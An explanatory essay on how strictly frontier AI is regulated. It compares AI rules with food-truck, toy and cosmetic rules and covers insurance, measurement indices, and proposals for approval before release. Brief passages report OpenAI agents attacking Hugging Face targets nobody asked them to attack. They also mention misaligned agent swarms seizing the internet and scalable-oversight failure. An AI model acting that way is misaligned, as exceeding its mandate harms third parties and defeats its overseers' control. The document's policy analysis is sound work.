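Weil also wants to require developers to carry insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. In the example, an insurer liable for the whole $1 trillion would save an average of $500 million a year if the company adopted the safeguard. The insurer could pass on most of that saving as a lower premium, giving the company a good reason to spend the $200 million.

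No insurer could pay $1 trillion. The broker Aon estimated the capital of all the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, at a little over $700 billion at the end of 2024. Reinsurers also need that capital to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Anthropic's warning to its investors about the insurance industry's capacity is therefore realistic.

Nuclear power is the usual model for a compromise. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a large American reactor must carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the reactor owners contribute to a pool, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Above that limit the owners owe nothing, and Congress decides what to do. The pool gives each owner a reason to care about its competitors' safety, which would be useful among frontier developers. But the cap is a subsidy, because an accident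 can cost far more than the owners would have to pay. Japan's government puts the cost of the Fukushima accident at around ten times the American limit.

Insurance can make people less careful, because someone else pays for their mistakes, so it does not always reduce risk. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in 2004 that traffic deaths rose when American states made car insurance compulsory and more drivers bought it.

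Insurers reduce risk when they can measure it, check a customer's precautions and charge careful customers less. They also need to bear enough of the loss to make checking worthwhile, while leaving the customer with some of it. Steam boilers met these conditions in the nineteenth century. They exploded often enough to give insurers good data, and an inspector could see whether one was in bad condition. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, built its business on such inspections.

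Insurers might manage something similar for common chatbot harms, once there are enough claims to learn from. Catastrophic risk from frontier models meets almost none of the conditions, because there are few developers, no past losses and no agreed test of whether a model is safe. Insurers may refuse to cover a risk they can't measure. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from a business's general liability policy.

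## How regulatory stringency and gaps are measured

Researchers mostly use four methods to compare how strictly governments regulate different trades: counting the binding words in the rules, counting the steps a business must complete before it opens, scoring the rules against a checklist, and comparing a regulator's staff and budget with its workload. Researchers who study AI law have adapted some of these methods and added a few of their own.

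### Counting words

RegData is the best-known attempt to quantify American regulation. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research institute at George Mason University, launched it in 2012. A program searches the Code of Federal Regulations, which compiles the rules of all federal agencies, for five terms that usually signal a duty or a ban: "shall," "must," "may not," "required" and "prohibited." It counts each occurrence as one restriction (McLaughlin, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023, *RegData U.S. 5.0 User's Guide*).

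The program then estimates how likely it is that each part of the code, usually a set of rules on one subject, concerns a particular industry. A part might have an 80 percent chance of being relevant, in an example from the GW Regulatory Studies Center at George Washington University. To get an industry's total, researchers multiply each part's restrictions by its relevance and add up the results:

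industry restrictions = sum over all parts of (restrictions in the part × relevance to the industry)

Suppose the whole code had only three parts.

| Invented part | Restrictions | Relevance to food service | Relevance to software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food labeling | 200 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Workplace safety | 500 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Export controls | 300 | 0 | 0.4 |

Food service would have 160 + 50 = 210 restrictions, and software would have 50 + 120 = 170.

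The Code of Federal Regulations had 1,315,435 restrictions in 2022, according to the preliminary release of RegData 5.0. That release did not divide them by industry, but version 4.0 did. Averaged over the years version 4.0 covers, food and beverage stores had 12,854 restrictions, and data processing and hosting had 317. Neither category quite fits the comparison between sandwiches and AI, so this gap supports it less strongly than it appears to. Grocery stores are not food trucks, and the industry classification that RegData uses has no code for AI developers.

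More seriously, RegData's main dataset contains only federal rules, so it omits nearly all the rules a New York taco vendor must follow, along with California's SB 53 and the letter that took Fable off the market. Mercatus has a companion dataset for state rules, but most of the vendor's rules come from the city.

The count also doesn't measure how strict each rule is. A rule that hot food must stay above 140°F adds one restriction, and so would a rule that set the minimum at 90°F. In RegData 3.2, fish farming had 48,843 federal restrictions in 2019 and cattle ranching had 3,761. More federal agencies regulate fish farms, and each writes its own rules, so the difference surely doesn't mean that fish farms are 13 times as dangerous.

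The count of restrictions can also fall when agencies move rules into outside documents. McLaughlin and colleagues found 5,606 fewer restrictions in 2022 than in 2021, which surprised them because the total had fallen only a handful of times in half a century. They traced most of the drop to the Environmental Protection Agency, which had moved requirements into documents that the code cites. Companies still had to obey those requirements. Without the agency's two changes, the total would have risen by about 4,000.

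The tests that toys must pass are in a private standard, ASTM F963, so a program that reads only the Code of Federal Regulations would find very little toy regulation.

RegData is better at tracking one industry over time. Its creators, Omar Al-Ubaydli and Patrick McLaughlin, reported in 2017 that the count for air transportation fell after Congress deregulated airlines. Other economists have found that RegData often misses deregulation. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2026) used the same five terms and found 9,751 fewer restrictions after President Trump's first year back in office, a decline of 0.87 percent. The decline is small for an administration that campaigned against regulation, and it barely changed when the center included or excluded certain sections of the code.

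Law and McLaughlin (2021), in *Industry Size and Regulation*, compared 81 industries and found that larger ones face more restrictions in most states. Frontier AI became a large industry only recently, so a low count of restrictions may partly reflect its age. That would explain the gap between AI and food, but it would not show that the gap is harmless.

### Counting steps

Economists also count the steps required to open a business. In a 2002 study of 85 countries, Simeon Djankov and colleagues recorded how many official procedures were needed to start a company, how many days they took and how much they cost. The number of procedures ranged from 2 in Canada to 21 in the Dominican Republic. Countries with more procedures had more corruption and larger unofficial economies, but their products were no safer or better.

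The World Bank built its *Doing Business* rankings on this method, then abandoned them in 2021 after finding irregularities in the data for several countries. The US Chamber of Commerce Foundation used a similar method for food trucks and found an average of 45 procedures.

Levine's version of the claim is about permission, so counting required approvals is a good way to test it. A frontier developer in California needs no approvals before its first sale, while a New York food truck vendor needs four: a badge, a supervisory license, a truck permit and a successful inspection.

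When regulation is measured by counting steps, applying for a supervisory license is one step even if the applicant waits years for it, and a drug company's clinical trial could also be one step. The method also relies on the official version of each procedure, so a restaurant owner who makes three trips to get one signature has completed one procedure. The Institute for Justice's *Roadblocks for Restaurants* argues that cities often explain their building and food rules badly and enforce them inconsistently, and that this hurts independent restaurants more than chains.

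The count excludes fines and recalls because they come after a business opens, so the EU's power to fine a developer 3 percent of its turnover would add nothing to it.

### Scoring rules against a checklist

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, scores regulation by asking governments the same long list of questions. According to the OECD's *Product Market Regulation Indicators*, national officials cite the relevant laws in their answers, which OECD staff check and score from 0 (friendly to competition) to 6 (a serious barrier to it).

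One question asks how many public and private bodies an entrepreneur must contact to start a limited liability company. The scores are:

- 0 for no more than one body
- 1.5 for two or three
- 3 for four or five
- 4.5 for six or seven
- 6 for eight or more

A New York food truck owner deals with five government departments, so a similar question about food trucks would give a score of 3.

The OECD combines the answers into 15 indicators, then averages those into six broader ones, the six into two, and the two into a single score for the country. Each component has equal weight at every stage, so one answer has little effect on the total. For example, a question about whether the government publishes guidance on assessing the impact of new rules makes up a tenth of its indicator. That indicator is one of two in its group, the group is one of three, and the three make up half of the final score.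 The question's weight is therefore 1/10 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/120. Going from the worst answer to the best would improve a country's overall score by 6/120, or 0.05 points.

Equal weights are simple and hard to manipulate, but they imply that having no guidance on impact assessments is exactly as bad as several other faults in the same indicator. The OECD has no evidence that this is true.

In its note on the United States, the OECD finds that the country had more regulatory barriers and a more burdensome licensing system than the average member in January 2024. Real estate agents and architects face stricter rules than the OECD average, while accountants face very light ones. For sectors where states make the rules, the US answers describe New York State, so the results may not represent Texas or Florida well.

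The index covers energy, transport, telecommunications, six professions, shops, pharmacies and digital markets. It has no indicator for restaurants or AI. Its digital markets section covers competition among large platforms, not the safety of their products.

The larger problem is that the OECD index treats strictness as a burden. It would count a food truck's permit as a barrier to entry without counting the food poisoning it prevents. The index also mostly measures the law as written, as the OECD acknowledges, so a country that never enforces its rules gets the same score as one that enforces the same rules every day.

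### Counting inspectors

Measures of capacity address enforcement directly. The simplest is how often a business can expect a visit:

inspections per business each year = inspectors × inspections each can do ÷ number of businesses

The FDA has long advised local health departments to have one inspector for every 280 to 320 food inspections a year. At 300 inspections each, New York would need about 19 inspectors to visit its 5,800 permitted carts and trucks once a year, and about 57 if the number of permits reaches 17,000 in 2031. Without new staff, the reform that lets more vendors work legally would also mean that each vendor is inspected less often, even though the inspection rules had not changed.

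By the same arithmetic, the EU looks very well staffed for frontier AI. The think tank CSIS reports that by May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified about 18 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people, or two per model. A food inspector at the FDA's recommended workload covers 300 trucks, so each model would get 600 times as much staff as each truck.

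Evaluating a model takes far longer than inspecting a truck, so a better measure is the share of the necessary work that a regulator can do. Suppose five people need eight weeks to evaluate a frontier model properly, or 40 person-weeks. A staff of 36, each working 46 weeks a year, could complete 41 evaluations, enough to test 18 models twice. If new abilities or safeguards made monthly tests of each model necessary, the same staff could do less than a fifth of the work. This share depends almost entirely on how often models need testing, which regulators do not yet know.

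Budgets can be similarly misleading. Toy regulation would look weak if measured only by government spending, because manufacturers pay for the laboratory tests. CAISI's small budget is stronger evidence of an enforcement gap than a small toy-safety budget would be, because no law makes AI developers pay an outside laboratory to test their models.

### Counting and scoring AI laws

The 2025 edition of Stanford University's annual *AI Index* counted 59 AI-related US federal regulations in 2024, up from 25 in 2023, and 131 AI laws passed by US states, up from 49. These figures show that legislators are paying attention to AI, but they are very little help in judging how strictly frontier developers are regulated. Many of the state laws concern fake images in elections or pornography, and a state could pass several of these without regulating models that help people make pathogens.

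Several studies from 2026 score AI laws instead of counting them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries partly on a checklist that includes whether mandatory duties for general-purpose, generative or frontier models are in force. A separate item covers laws that have passed but not taken effect and laws that only promote AI. This distinction is useful because New York's RAISE Act does not bind anyone until January. But an item that records only whether duties exist gives the same score to a law with a maximum fine of $1 million and one with a maximum of 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

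*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sorts governments by the most binding kind of document they have on general-purpose AI. The EU, South Korea, Australia and Brazil have hard law, while Britain, Japan and Singapore have only soft law, such as voluntary guidance. India and Kenya have strategies. The categories are based on a document's legal form, not what it requires, so Brazil and the EU are in the same category.

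Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, try to avoid this problem by scoring all of a government's official AI policies together. They cover the policies in place in seven countries and the EU on August 15, 2026. For each criterion, they define in advance what earns each score, and they cite the provision that justifies the score they give. They also record separately whether a policy is legally binding and how detailed it is. This is important for the United States, where the government has published detailed but voluntary guidance on managing AI risks.

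A reader who disagrees with one of Prabhakar and colleagues' scores can check the provision and change the score. But like the OECD, Prabhakar and colleagues assess written provisions. They do not estimate whether anyone enforces the provisions or whether they make AI safer.

### Comparing frontier laws clause by clause

CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals for frontier AI, including six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish some version of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks. CSIS concludes that governments increasingly agree on how to regulate frontier models, but not on which models and dangers to include.

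A comparison of incident-reporting rules needs to include which incidents companies must report as well as how quickly. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. New York requires a report in far fewer cases, but its 72-hour deadline is shorter than most of the EU's, so a table that listed only deadlines would make New York look stricter.

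Thresholds are also hard to compare without knowing which models exceed them. Epoch AI estimates that only three models were above 10^26 operations in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5). CSIS therefore expects that laws like California's would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. This is probably an undercount, because developers rarely publish how much computing power they used and all three models date from 2025. If outsiders can't tell which companies a law covers, they can't measure its coverage gap.

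Such comparisons go out of date quickly. CSIS's analysis ends in June 2026 and gives 15 days as the usual reporting deadline in Illinois, but the act that Governor Pritzker signed in July allows 72 hours.

### Matching hazards to rules

Finding a coverage gap requires a list of hazards as well as a list of rules. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) checks how well 684 federal documents cover 24 kinds of AI risk and 14 sectors of the economy. The documents come from AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies compiled by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

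Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model, scored the documents. A document got a 1 if it did not mention a risk, a 2 if it mentioned the risk in a few sentences, and a 3 if it described specific measures against it. The model was chosen after several models were compared with human experts on six documents, which is a small test for a study of this size.

The researchers compared these scores with a survey in which 272 experts rated how vulnerable each sector was to each risk, from 1 to 5. For every pair of a risk and a sector, they calculated an "attention divergence":

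attention divergence = (vulnerability − 1) ÷ 4 − sector's share of the documents on that risk

Suppose experts rate health care's vulnerability to privacy breaches at 4, which becomes 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. If 200 documents mention privacy breaches and 40 of them also mention health care, the sector's share is 0.20. The divergence is 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55, so health care gets less attention than its vulnerability might suggest.

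A second score also accounts for how much detail the documents give. If 12 of the 40 documents describe specific measures, the depth is 0.30. The researchers raise this to 0.37 so that brief mentions still count. They then multiply it by the share and take the square root, which gives √(0.20 × 0.37) = 0.27. The divergence is then 0.48, or 0.61 if none of the 40 documents had any detail.

Each sector's score is the square root of the average of its 24 squared divergences. Squaring gives extra weight to large mismatches. It also removes the minus signs, so receiving too much attention can raise a sector's score. That should not matter much, because most of the divergences are positive.

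Finance, health care and social assistance received less attention than their vulnerability ratings suggested, while public administration and national security received a lot. Few documents discussed environmental harm or the risks of many AI agents interacting. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it described specific measures in detail.

Hung and colleagues warn that these mismatches do not prove a sector lacks regulation. AGORA generally leaves out laws that apply to everybody, and banks and hospitals are among the most heavily regulated businesses in the country. The study also counts proposals alongside enacted rules, so a bill that died in committee can raise a sector's score. Its coverage ends on January 20, 2026, several months before the government blocked Fable.

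A document can also cover a hazard in detail but miss incidents that actually happen. SB 53 would probably score 3 for cyberattacks by AI, yet according to California, it did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack. Finding that gap required comparing the law's definition with a real incident.

### An illustration with five products

The studies described here compare AI laws with one another, so they can't show whether a frontier model faces stricter rules than a food truck. The six parts of a regulatory regime allow a rough comparison between the two. The example below, which scores each part from 0 to 3, is an illustration, not a validated index.

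| Part | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate | None | Register or notify | Pass an outside test | Get an official permit |
| Standards | None | Company sets its own | General duty to make the product safe | Measurable limits |
| Inspection or testing | None | Officials see documents | Officials may inspect or test | Regular checks are compulsory |
| Incident reporting | No duty | Only narrow or extreme cases | Serious harm | Dangerous defects, even before harm |
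| Power to stop sale | None | Only through a court | After a set process | On the spot |
| Penalties | None | Fines below 0.1% of revenue | Fines of 0.1 to 1%, or seizure and prosecution | Fines above 1% |

The penalty scores are based on assumed annual sales of $300,000 for a food truck, $5 billion for a toy company and $10 billion for a frontier developer. They leave out lawsuits, which all five sellers face.

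| | Food truck, New York | Toy, US | Cosmetic, US | Frontier model, California | Frontier model, EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Standards | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Inspection or testing | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Incident reporting | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Power to stop sale | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Penalties | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Average, equal weights** | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
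| **Average if permission is half the score** | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| **Average if penalties are half the score** | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

Some of these scores are debatable. The food truck's score of 1 for incident reporting is based on the FDA's model code, which requires operators to close and notify officials in an apparent outbreak of illness, but New York writes its own rules. The EU's score of 2 depends on the Commission's broad reading of "serious incident" being right.

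With equal weights, the food truck and the toy tie for the highest score. If permission makes up half of the score, the food truck leads by a wide margin, and the frontier model under EU rules falls far behind it. If penalties make up half, the frontier model under EU rules scores highest, slightly ahead of the truck and the toy. People who agree about what every rule requires may therefore still disagree about whether the EU regulates AI more strictly than New York regulates food trucks, because they weight the rules differently.

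California's frontier model scores lower than the cosmetic in all six parts, so it ranks below the cosmetic under any set of weights. The EU's model matches the cosmetic in five parts and scores higher on penalties, so it can never rank below the cosmetic.

The California column leaves out the federal government. Commerce took Fable off the market the same day it sent its letter, which would justify a 3 for the power to stop a sale. That would raise the average from 0.7 to 1.2, still the lowest of the five. If the White House's request to OpenAI also counts as a permit requirement, the permission score rises from 0 to 3 and the average reaches 1.7, just below the cosmetic. If permission also makes up half of the score, the American frontier model gets 2.2, well above the EU's model and almost level with the toy. Whether the United States has a de facto licensing system therefore affects the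 comparison more than any clause in SB 53.

All these scores also assume perfect enforcement. The Immigration Research Initiative estimates that a quarter of New York's food vendors could get a permit in 2024. If the city's permit and inspection rules reached only those vendors, the truck's scores of 3 for permits and inspections would each fall to 0.75, and its average would drop from 2.5 to 1.75, slightly below the cosmetic's 1.83. A fair ranking would have to reduce the other scores the same way, using the share of cosmetics factories that the FDA inspects and the share of frontier models that the AI Office tests.

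## Whether a greater hazard calls for stricter rules

Written out in full, the argument behind the sandwich comparison looks like this:

1. Ordinary trades, such as food trucks, face stricter rules than frontier AI.
2. Frontier AI could do far more harm than those trades.
3. Rules should be stricter when the possible harm is greater.
4. Therefore governments regulate frontier AI too little.

The claim that frontier AI is less regulated than ordinary trades holds when comparing a frontier model in California with a New York food truck, but not for every trade or every AI law. The case for stricter AI rules doesn't depend on it holding everywhere. If frontier AI could kill a million people, regulating it exactly like a food truck might still be far too lenient, so it matters more whether AI could do that much harm and whether greater harm calls for stricter rules.

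### How likely a catastrophe would have to be

Health agencies can use hospital records and laboratory tests to estimate how much harm food does. The latest official US estimate, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025, is that major foodborne pathogens killed 931 people in 2019. A 2011 CDC estimate was higher, at about 3,000 deaths a year, mainly because it also included illnesses with no identified cause.

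Nobody can count the deaths from an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened. But anyone can calculate how likely one would have to be to kill as many people in an average year as food does:

matching probability per year = yearly deaths from food ÷ deaths in the catastrophe

| Americans killed in the catastrophe | Yearly probability that matches 931 food deaths | Yearly probability that matches 3,000 food deaths |
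|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 3 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 33 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 330 |
| 10 million | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 340 million (everyone) | 1 in 365,000 | 1 in 113,000 |

If AI has more than about a 1 in 1,100 chance each year of killing a million Americans, it is deadlier on average than contaminated food, at least by the newer estimate of 931 deaths a year. The threshold for food trucks alone would be much lower, because most of those deaths did not come from truck food. But the deaths happened despite inspections and food codes, so the estimate understates how dangerous food would be without rules.

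Some frightening accidents would not pass this test. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in September that a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). Economists led by Sandra Hoffmann of the US Department of Agriculture estimate that foodborne illness costs the country about $75 billion a year. An attack that did $300 billion of damage would need a 25 percent chance of happening each year to cost as much on average.

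### Why the probability is disputed

Estimates of the probability rest on judgment and differ enormously. *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, the podcast host Liron Shapira's transcript of a late 2025 debate, records both men's estimates. Ball, a former White House adviser, put the chance of AI taking over the world and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01 percent. Tegmark put the chance of losing control of AI at over 90 percent if the United States continued without anything like a Food and Drug Administration for AI.

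Ball's estimate is less reassuring than he meant it to be. Although he is a confident skeptic, his figure puts AI in about the same range as foodborne illness. Spread evenly over 20 years, 0.01 percent is a chance of 1 in 200,000 each year. If the event killed every American, that would average 1,700 deaths a year, nearly twice the CDC's newer figure for deaths from foodborne illness. If it killed half of them, the average would be 850. But Ball gave the figure on the spot and added "or something like that." He would have sounded just as skeptical if he had said 0.001 percent, which would put AI well below food.

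Tegmark bases his estimate partly on a calculation he made with three MIT students about one way to control a very capable AI, which is to have weaker systems supervise stronger ones. He told Shapira that this method failed 92 percent of the time in their most optimistic scenario. Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), reports higher success rates, between about 9 and 52 percent in four simplified games against a much stronger system. These results are a reason to doubt the method, but they don't show how likely anyone is to build such a system or whether other safeguards would work.

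Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how companies build it and how societies govern it. If he is right, a useful estimate of the risk has to specify which rules are in force. David Sacks, the White House adviser, doubts that the danger is so large, and told CBS News (2026), in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic."

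The Hugging Face hack makes some of these worries more credible, since OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. But Amodei concedes that the hack did little damage. It is good evidence that frontier models can misbehave in dangerous ways and much weaker evidence that they could soon kill a million people.

### When more danger justifies more rules

Possible harm alone does not determine how strict the rules should be. Cars kill about 40,000 Americans a year, over 40 times as many as the CDC's newer figure for food, but few people would conclude that the driving test should be 40 times as hard as the food vendors' exam. It also matters how much of the danger a rule would remove and what the rule would cost. A simple test is that a rule is worth having if

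yearly probability × harm × share of the risk removed > yearly cost of the rule

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an AI catastrophe that kills a million people, and that mandatory testing would reduce that chance by a tenth. Testing would then save an average of 100 lives a year. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at a little over $13 million, so the testing would be worth about $1.3 billion a year. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 100,000, the same testing would be worth only about $13 million a year, which might not cover its cost. A rule that didn't reduce the risk would be worth nothing, even if AI were very dangerous.

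Severe hazards also affect when the rules should apply. Tegmark pointed out in the debate that people usually learn to regulate a technology from its accidents. Governments required seat belts, for example, after many people had died in cars. He thinks this approach works well for technologies below a certain level of danger, but that hydrogen bombs and superintelligence are above it because even one mistake would be too many. Ball agreed that lawsuits handle such extreme risks badly.

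Their agreement supports the principle that the case for a check beforehand is strong when a single failure could be enormous and irreversible and the check would make it less likely. A greater hazard alone doesn't justify making every AI rule stricter. For example, a model's ability to help make a pathogen is no reason to require a longer summary of its training data.

### Two proposals for approval before release

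Tegmark wants an "FDA for AI." A company would have to persuade independent experts with no financial stake in the result that its model's benefits outweigh its harms. It would have to show, for instance, that the model won't teach terrorists to make bioweapons and that people can keep it under control. A company that couldn't show this would have to come back when it could. The law would not need to define superintelligence, because it would list the unacceptable outcomes and let the company decide how to prevent them.

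He also thinks requiring approval would change how companies spend money. By his rough estimate, the leading AI companies spend 1 percent of their budgets on safety, while drug companies spend far more on safety and clinical trials because a successful trial gets their product onto the market. He would be happy to start with one light requirement, that companies make a good quantitative case that a model will not overthrow the US government.

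Amodei came to a similar position later. His June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that Anthropic had preferred transparency laws, such as California's, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take. Rules written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He changed his mind after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how good AI had become at hacking, and he now wants rules modeled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

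Under his plan, a qualified third party would have to test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control
- automated AI research that could make the other three worse

The government could block a model or reverse its release, but only because of these dangers, and with protections against political favoritism. The testers could be officials or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects.

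Anthropic's accompanying framework, also called *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Anthropic), would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the same threshold the EU uses. It would apply only to companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

In November, Amodei called for further rules. According to Michael Parekh (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, the plan would cover training and internal use as well as release. Evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors sometimes do. A company would also have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.

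Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The difference is a good argument for making the rule binding. A company that waits 90 days alone gives its rivals three months to gain on it, but if they all have to wait, none is put at a disadvantage by waiting.

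Amodei also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down. Legislators should therefore check which companies each clause would help. But the plan would also let officials block Anthropic's products, so it is harder to dismiss as pure self-interest.

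### How aircraft and drugs assign the burden of proof

For both aircraft and drugs, the company has to produce the evidence. If the evidence is inconclusive, the product stays off the market.

An aircraft maker needs a type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design, and must show that the design complies with every applicable rule. The factory and each finished aircraft need separate approvals. For a large airliner, the maker must show that no single fault could cause a catastrophic failure and that such a failure is "extremely improbable," which FAA guidance treats as about once in a billion flight hours.

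Ball and Tegmark disagreed about what this means for AI. Ball said the FAA asks for specific statements about parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine, rather than proof that a plane won't crash. Tegmark replied that the government cares about the overall failure rate and lets companies decide how to achieve it. Both descriptions are partly right, but Ball's point is the bigger problem for an AI regulator. Engineers can calculate a failure rate of one in a billion because they have tested the parts and studied decades of accidents, but nobody can do that calculation for a frontier model yet.

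A drug company needs the FDA's permission before it tests a new drug on people. It then has to submit evidence from controlled trials that the drug is safe and works. Tegmark used thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, to explain the value of this system, but he wrongly described it as an American disaster. The drug harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide. The FDA knew of only 17 in the United States, where the drug never went on sale.

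The true story supports his case better. FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey thought the safety evidence was poor. Under the law at the time, a company could start selling a drug 60 days after applying unless the agency objected, so Kelsey kept asking for more data, which restarted the 60-day period. Congress changed the law in 1962 so that silence from the FDA no longer counted as permission.

Some AI proposals would bring back the older rule. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a framework in which CAISI, the US government's testing center, must evaluate a model before release but cannot block it. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer can release the model anyway. The institute argues that the requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up.

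Amodei's June essay leaves the burden of proof less clear than Tegmark's plan does. In one passage, Amodei says officials should block models that don't meet high standards of safety, so a developer would have to show that its model meets them. In another, he says they may block a model if someone determines that its risks are unacceptable, so a model with inconclusive tests could go on sale. Since tests of frontier models are often inconclusive, legislators would have to specify who bears the burden of proof.

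Prior approval can also fail when the regulator relies on the company for information. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after delegating much of the work to Boeing employees. One of the planes crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the software involved in the crashes. This is a good reason to let AI testers examine models directly rather than rely only on a company's reports.

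### Large companies and long queues

Sacks mainly objects that approval would protect the biggest AI companies. He called the idea "a DMV for AI," after the state motor vehicle departments that Americans associate with waiting in line (Kahn, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, 2026). He expects long queues of models awaiting approval, and rules that Anthropic could follow easily but startups and open-source developers could not.

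Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones, for example by exempting companies below a certain revenue. According to an article in Lawfare, startups dispute that such exemptions free them from the burden, because an exempt startup might still have to satisfy a large customer that follows the rules. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, objects that big business doesn't need to capture these rules because it created them.

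Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. This shows that a regulated trade can remain competitive, but restaurants are a favorable example because opening one costs far less than training a frontier model. That cost already keeps most startups from building frontier models, whether or not they need approval.

The length of the queue also depends on which companies have to join it. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier companies and thinks the government could test their models itself. The queue would not be long if each company released two models a year, but it might be if officials had to review every update. A badly designed rule would probably be riskiest for companies just above the threshold, which would pay nearly as much for testing as Google but have much less revenue.

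### Approval as a political weapon

A government that can approve models can use that power to punish companies it dislikes. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, a Cato Institute article, expects an approval agency to come under political pressure, particularly because AI models produce speech. But he thinks the informal American system is in some ways worse, because an agency like the FDA at least has to base decisions on technical grounds and follow a known process.

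Ball also worries that interest groups would use approval to stop harmless progress. He told Tegmark that he would not be very concerned about the outcome if the Supreme Court voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, though he wouldn't support such a law. But he expects a real agency to include unions and other groups that might reject a useful model because it threatened jobs. He also thinks licensing makes it more likely that a small group will use AI to rule over everyone else.

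Limiting the agency to a few named dangers, as Amodei proposes, would address much of this concern. Officials would have to connect a refusal to a danger such as biological weapons, and a company could challenge a refusal that was actually based on concerns about jobs. A future Congress could weaken these limits by adding to the list. But the June export controls on Anthropic's models showed that the United States already faces the political risk without having the limits.

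### Foreign rivals

Sacks also argues that requiring approval would handicap American companies against China, which would not adopt the same constraints. Kahn replies that China already has stricter rules on labeling AI-generated content, and that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material. Labeling rules don't slow the training of a frontier model, so they are weak evidence that China would accept the delays of an approval process.

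Tegmark thinks there are two AI races. One is for economic and military power, which countries can win with AI tools they control. The other is to build superintelligence before anyone can control it, which he calls a suicide race. He doubts that China's leaders would let a company build something that could overthrow them. If he is right, China has its own reasons to be careful with the most dangerous systems. But the Chinese government might judge the danger differently, or notice it too late.

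The harm from waiting depends on the size of the American lead, which Parekh reports Amodei puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If a 90-day wait delayed the next model by the full 90 days, it would use up a quarter to a half of that lead, and a few such waits in a row could use up all of it. The actual delay should be shorter, because people and older models could keep working in the meantime.

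Amodei also wants tighter export controls on China. These could preserve some of the lead, but they would make it harder to persuade China to slow down too.

### Resilience

Some researchers would focus on preparing society for dangerous AI instead of controlling individual models. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that societal resilience is the most neglected defense against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think people and organizations will determine how quickly its effects occur.

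Ball made a similar argument about pathogens. Anyone who wants to make one needs physical materials, so companies that sell custom DNA can check whether an order is dangerous. Unlike a rule for American developers, this check works whichever model the customer used, including a foreign one or one running on a private computer.

However, a society can build resilience to AI harms and also require approval for models. Anthropic's framework calls for DNA screening, early warning of new outbreaks and stockpiles of protective equipment alongside its rules for models. The company admits that it has fewer ideas for coping with AI that escapes control. Checking the model first may be one of the few defenses against that danger. Food safety also uses both, since hospitals treat food poisoning and inspectors check food trucks.

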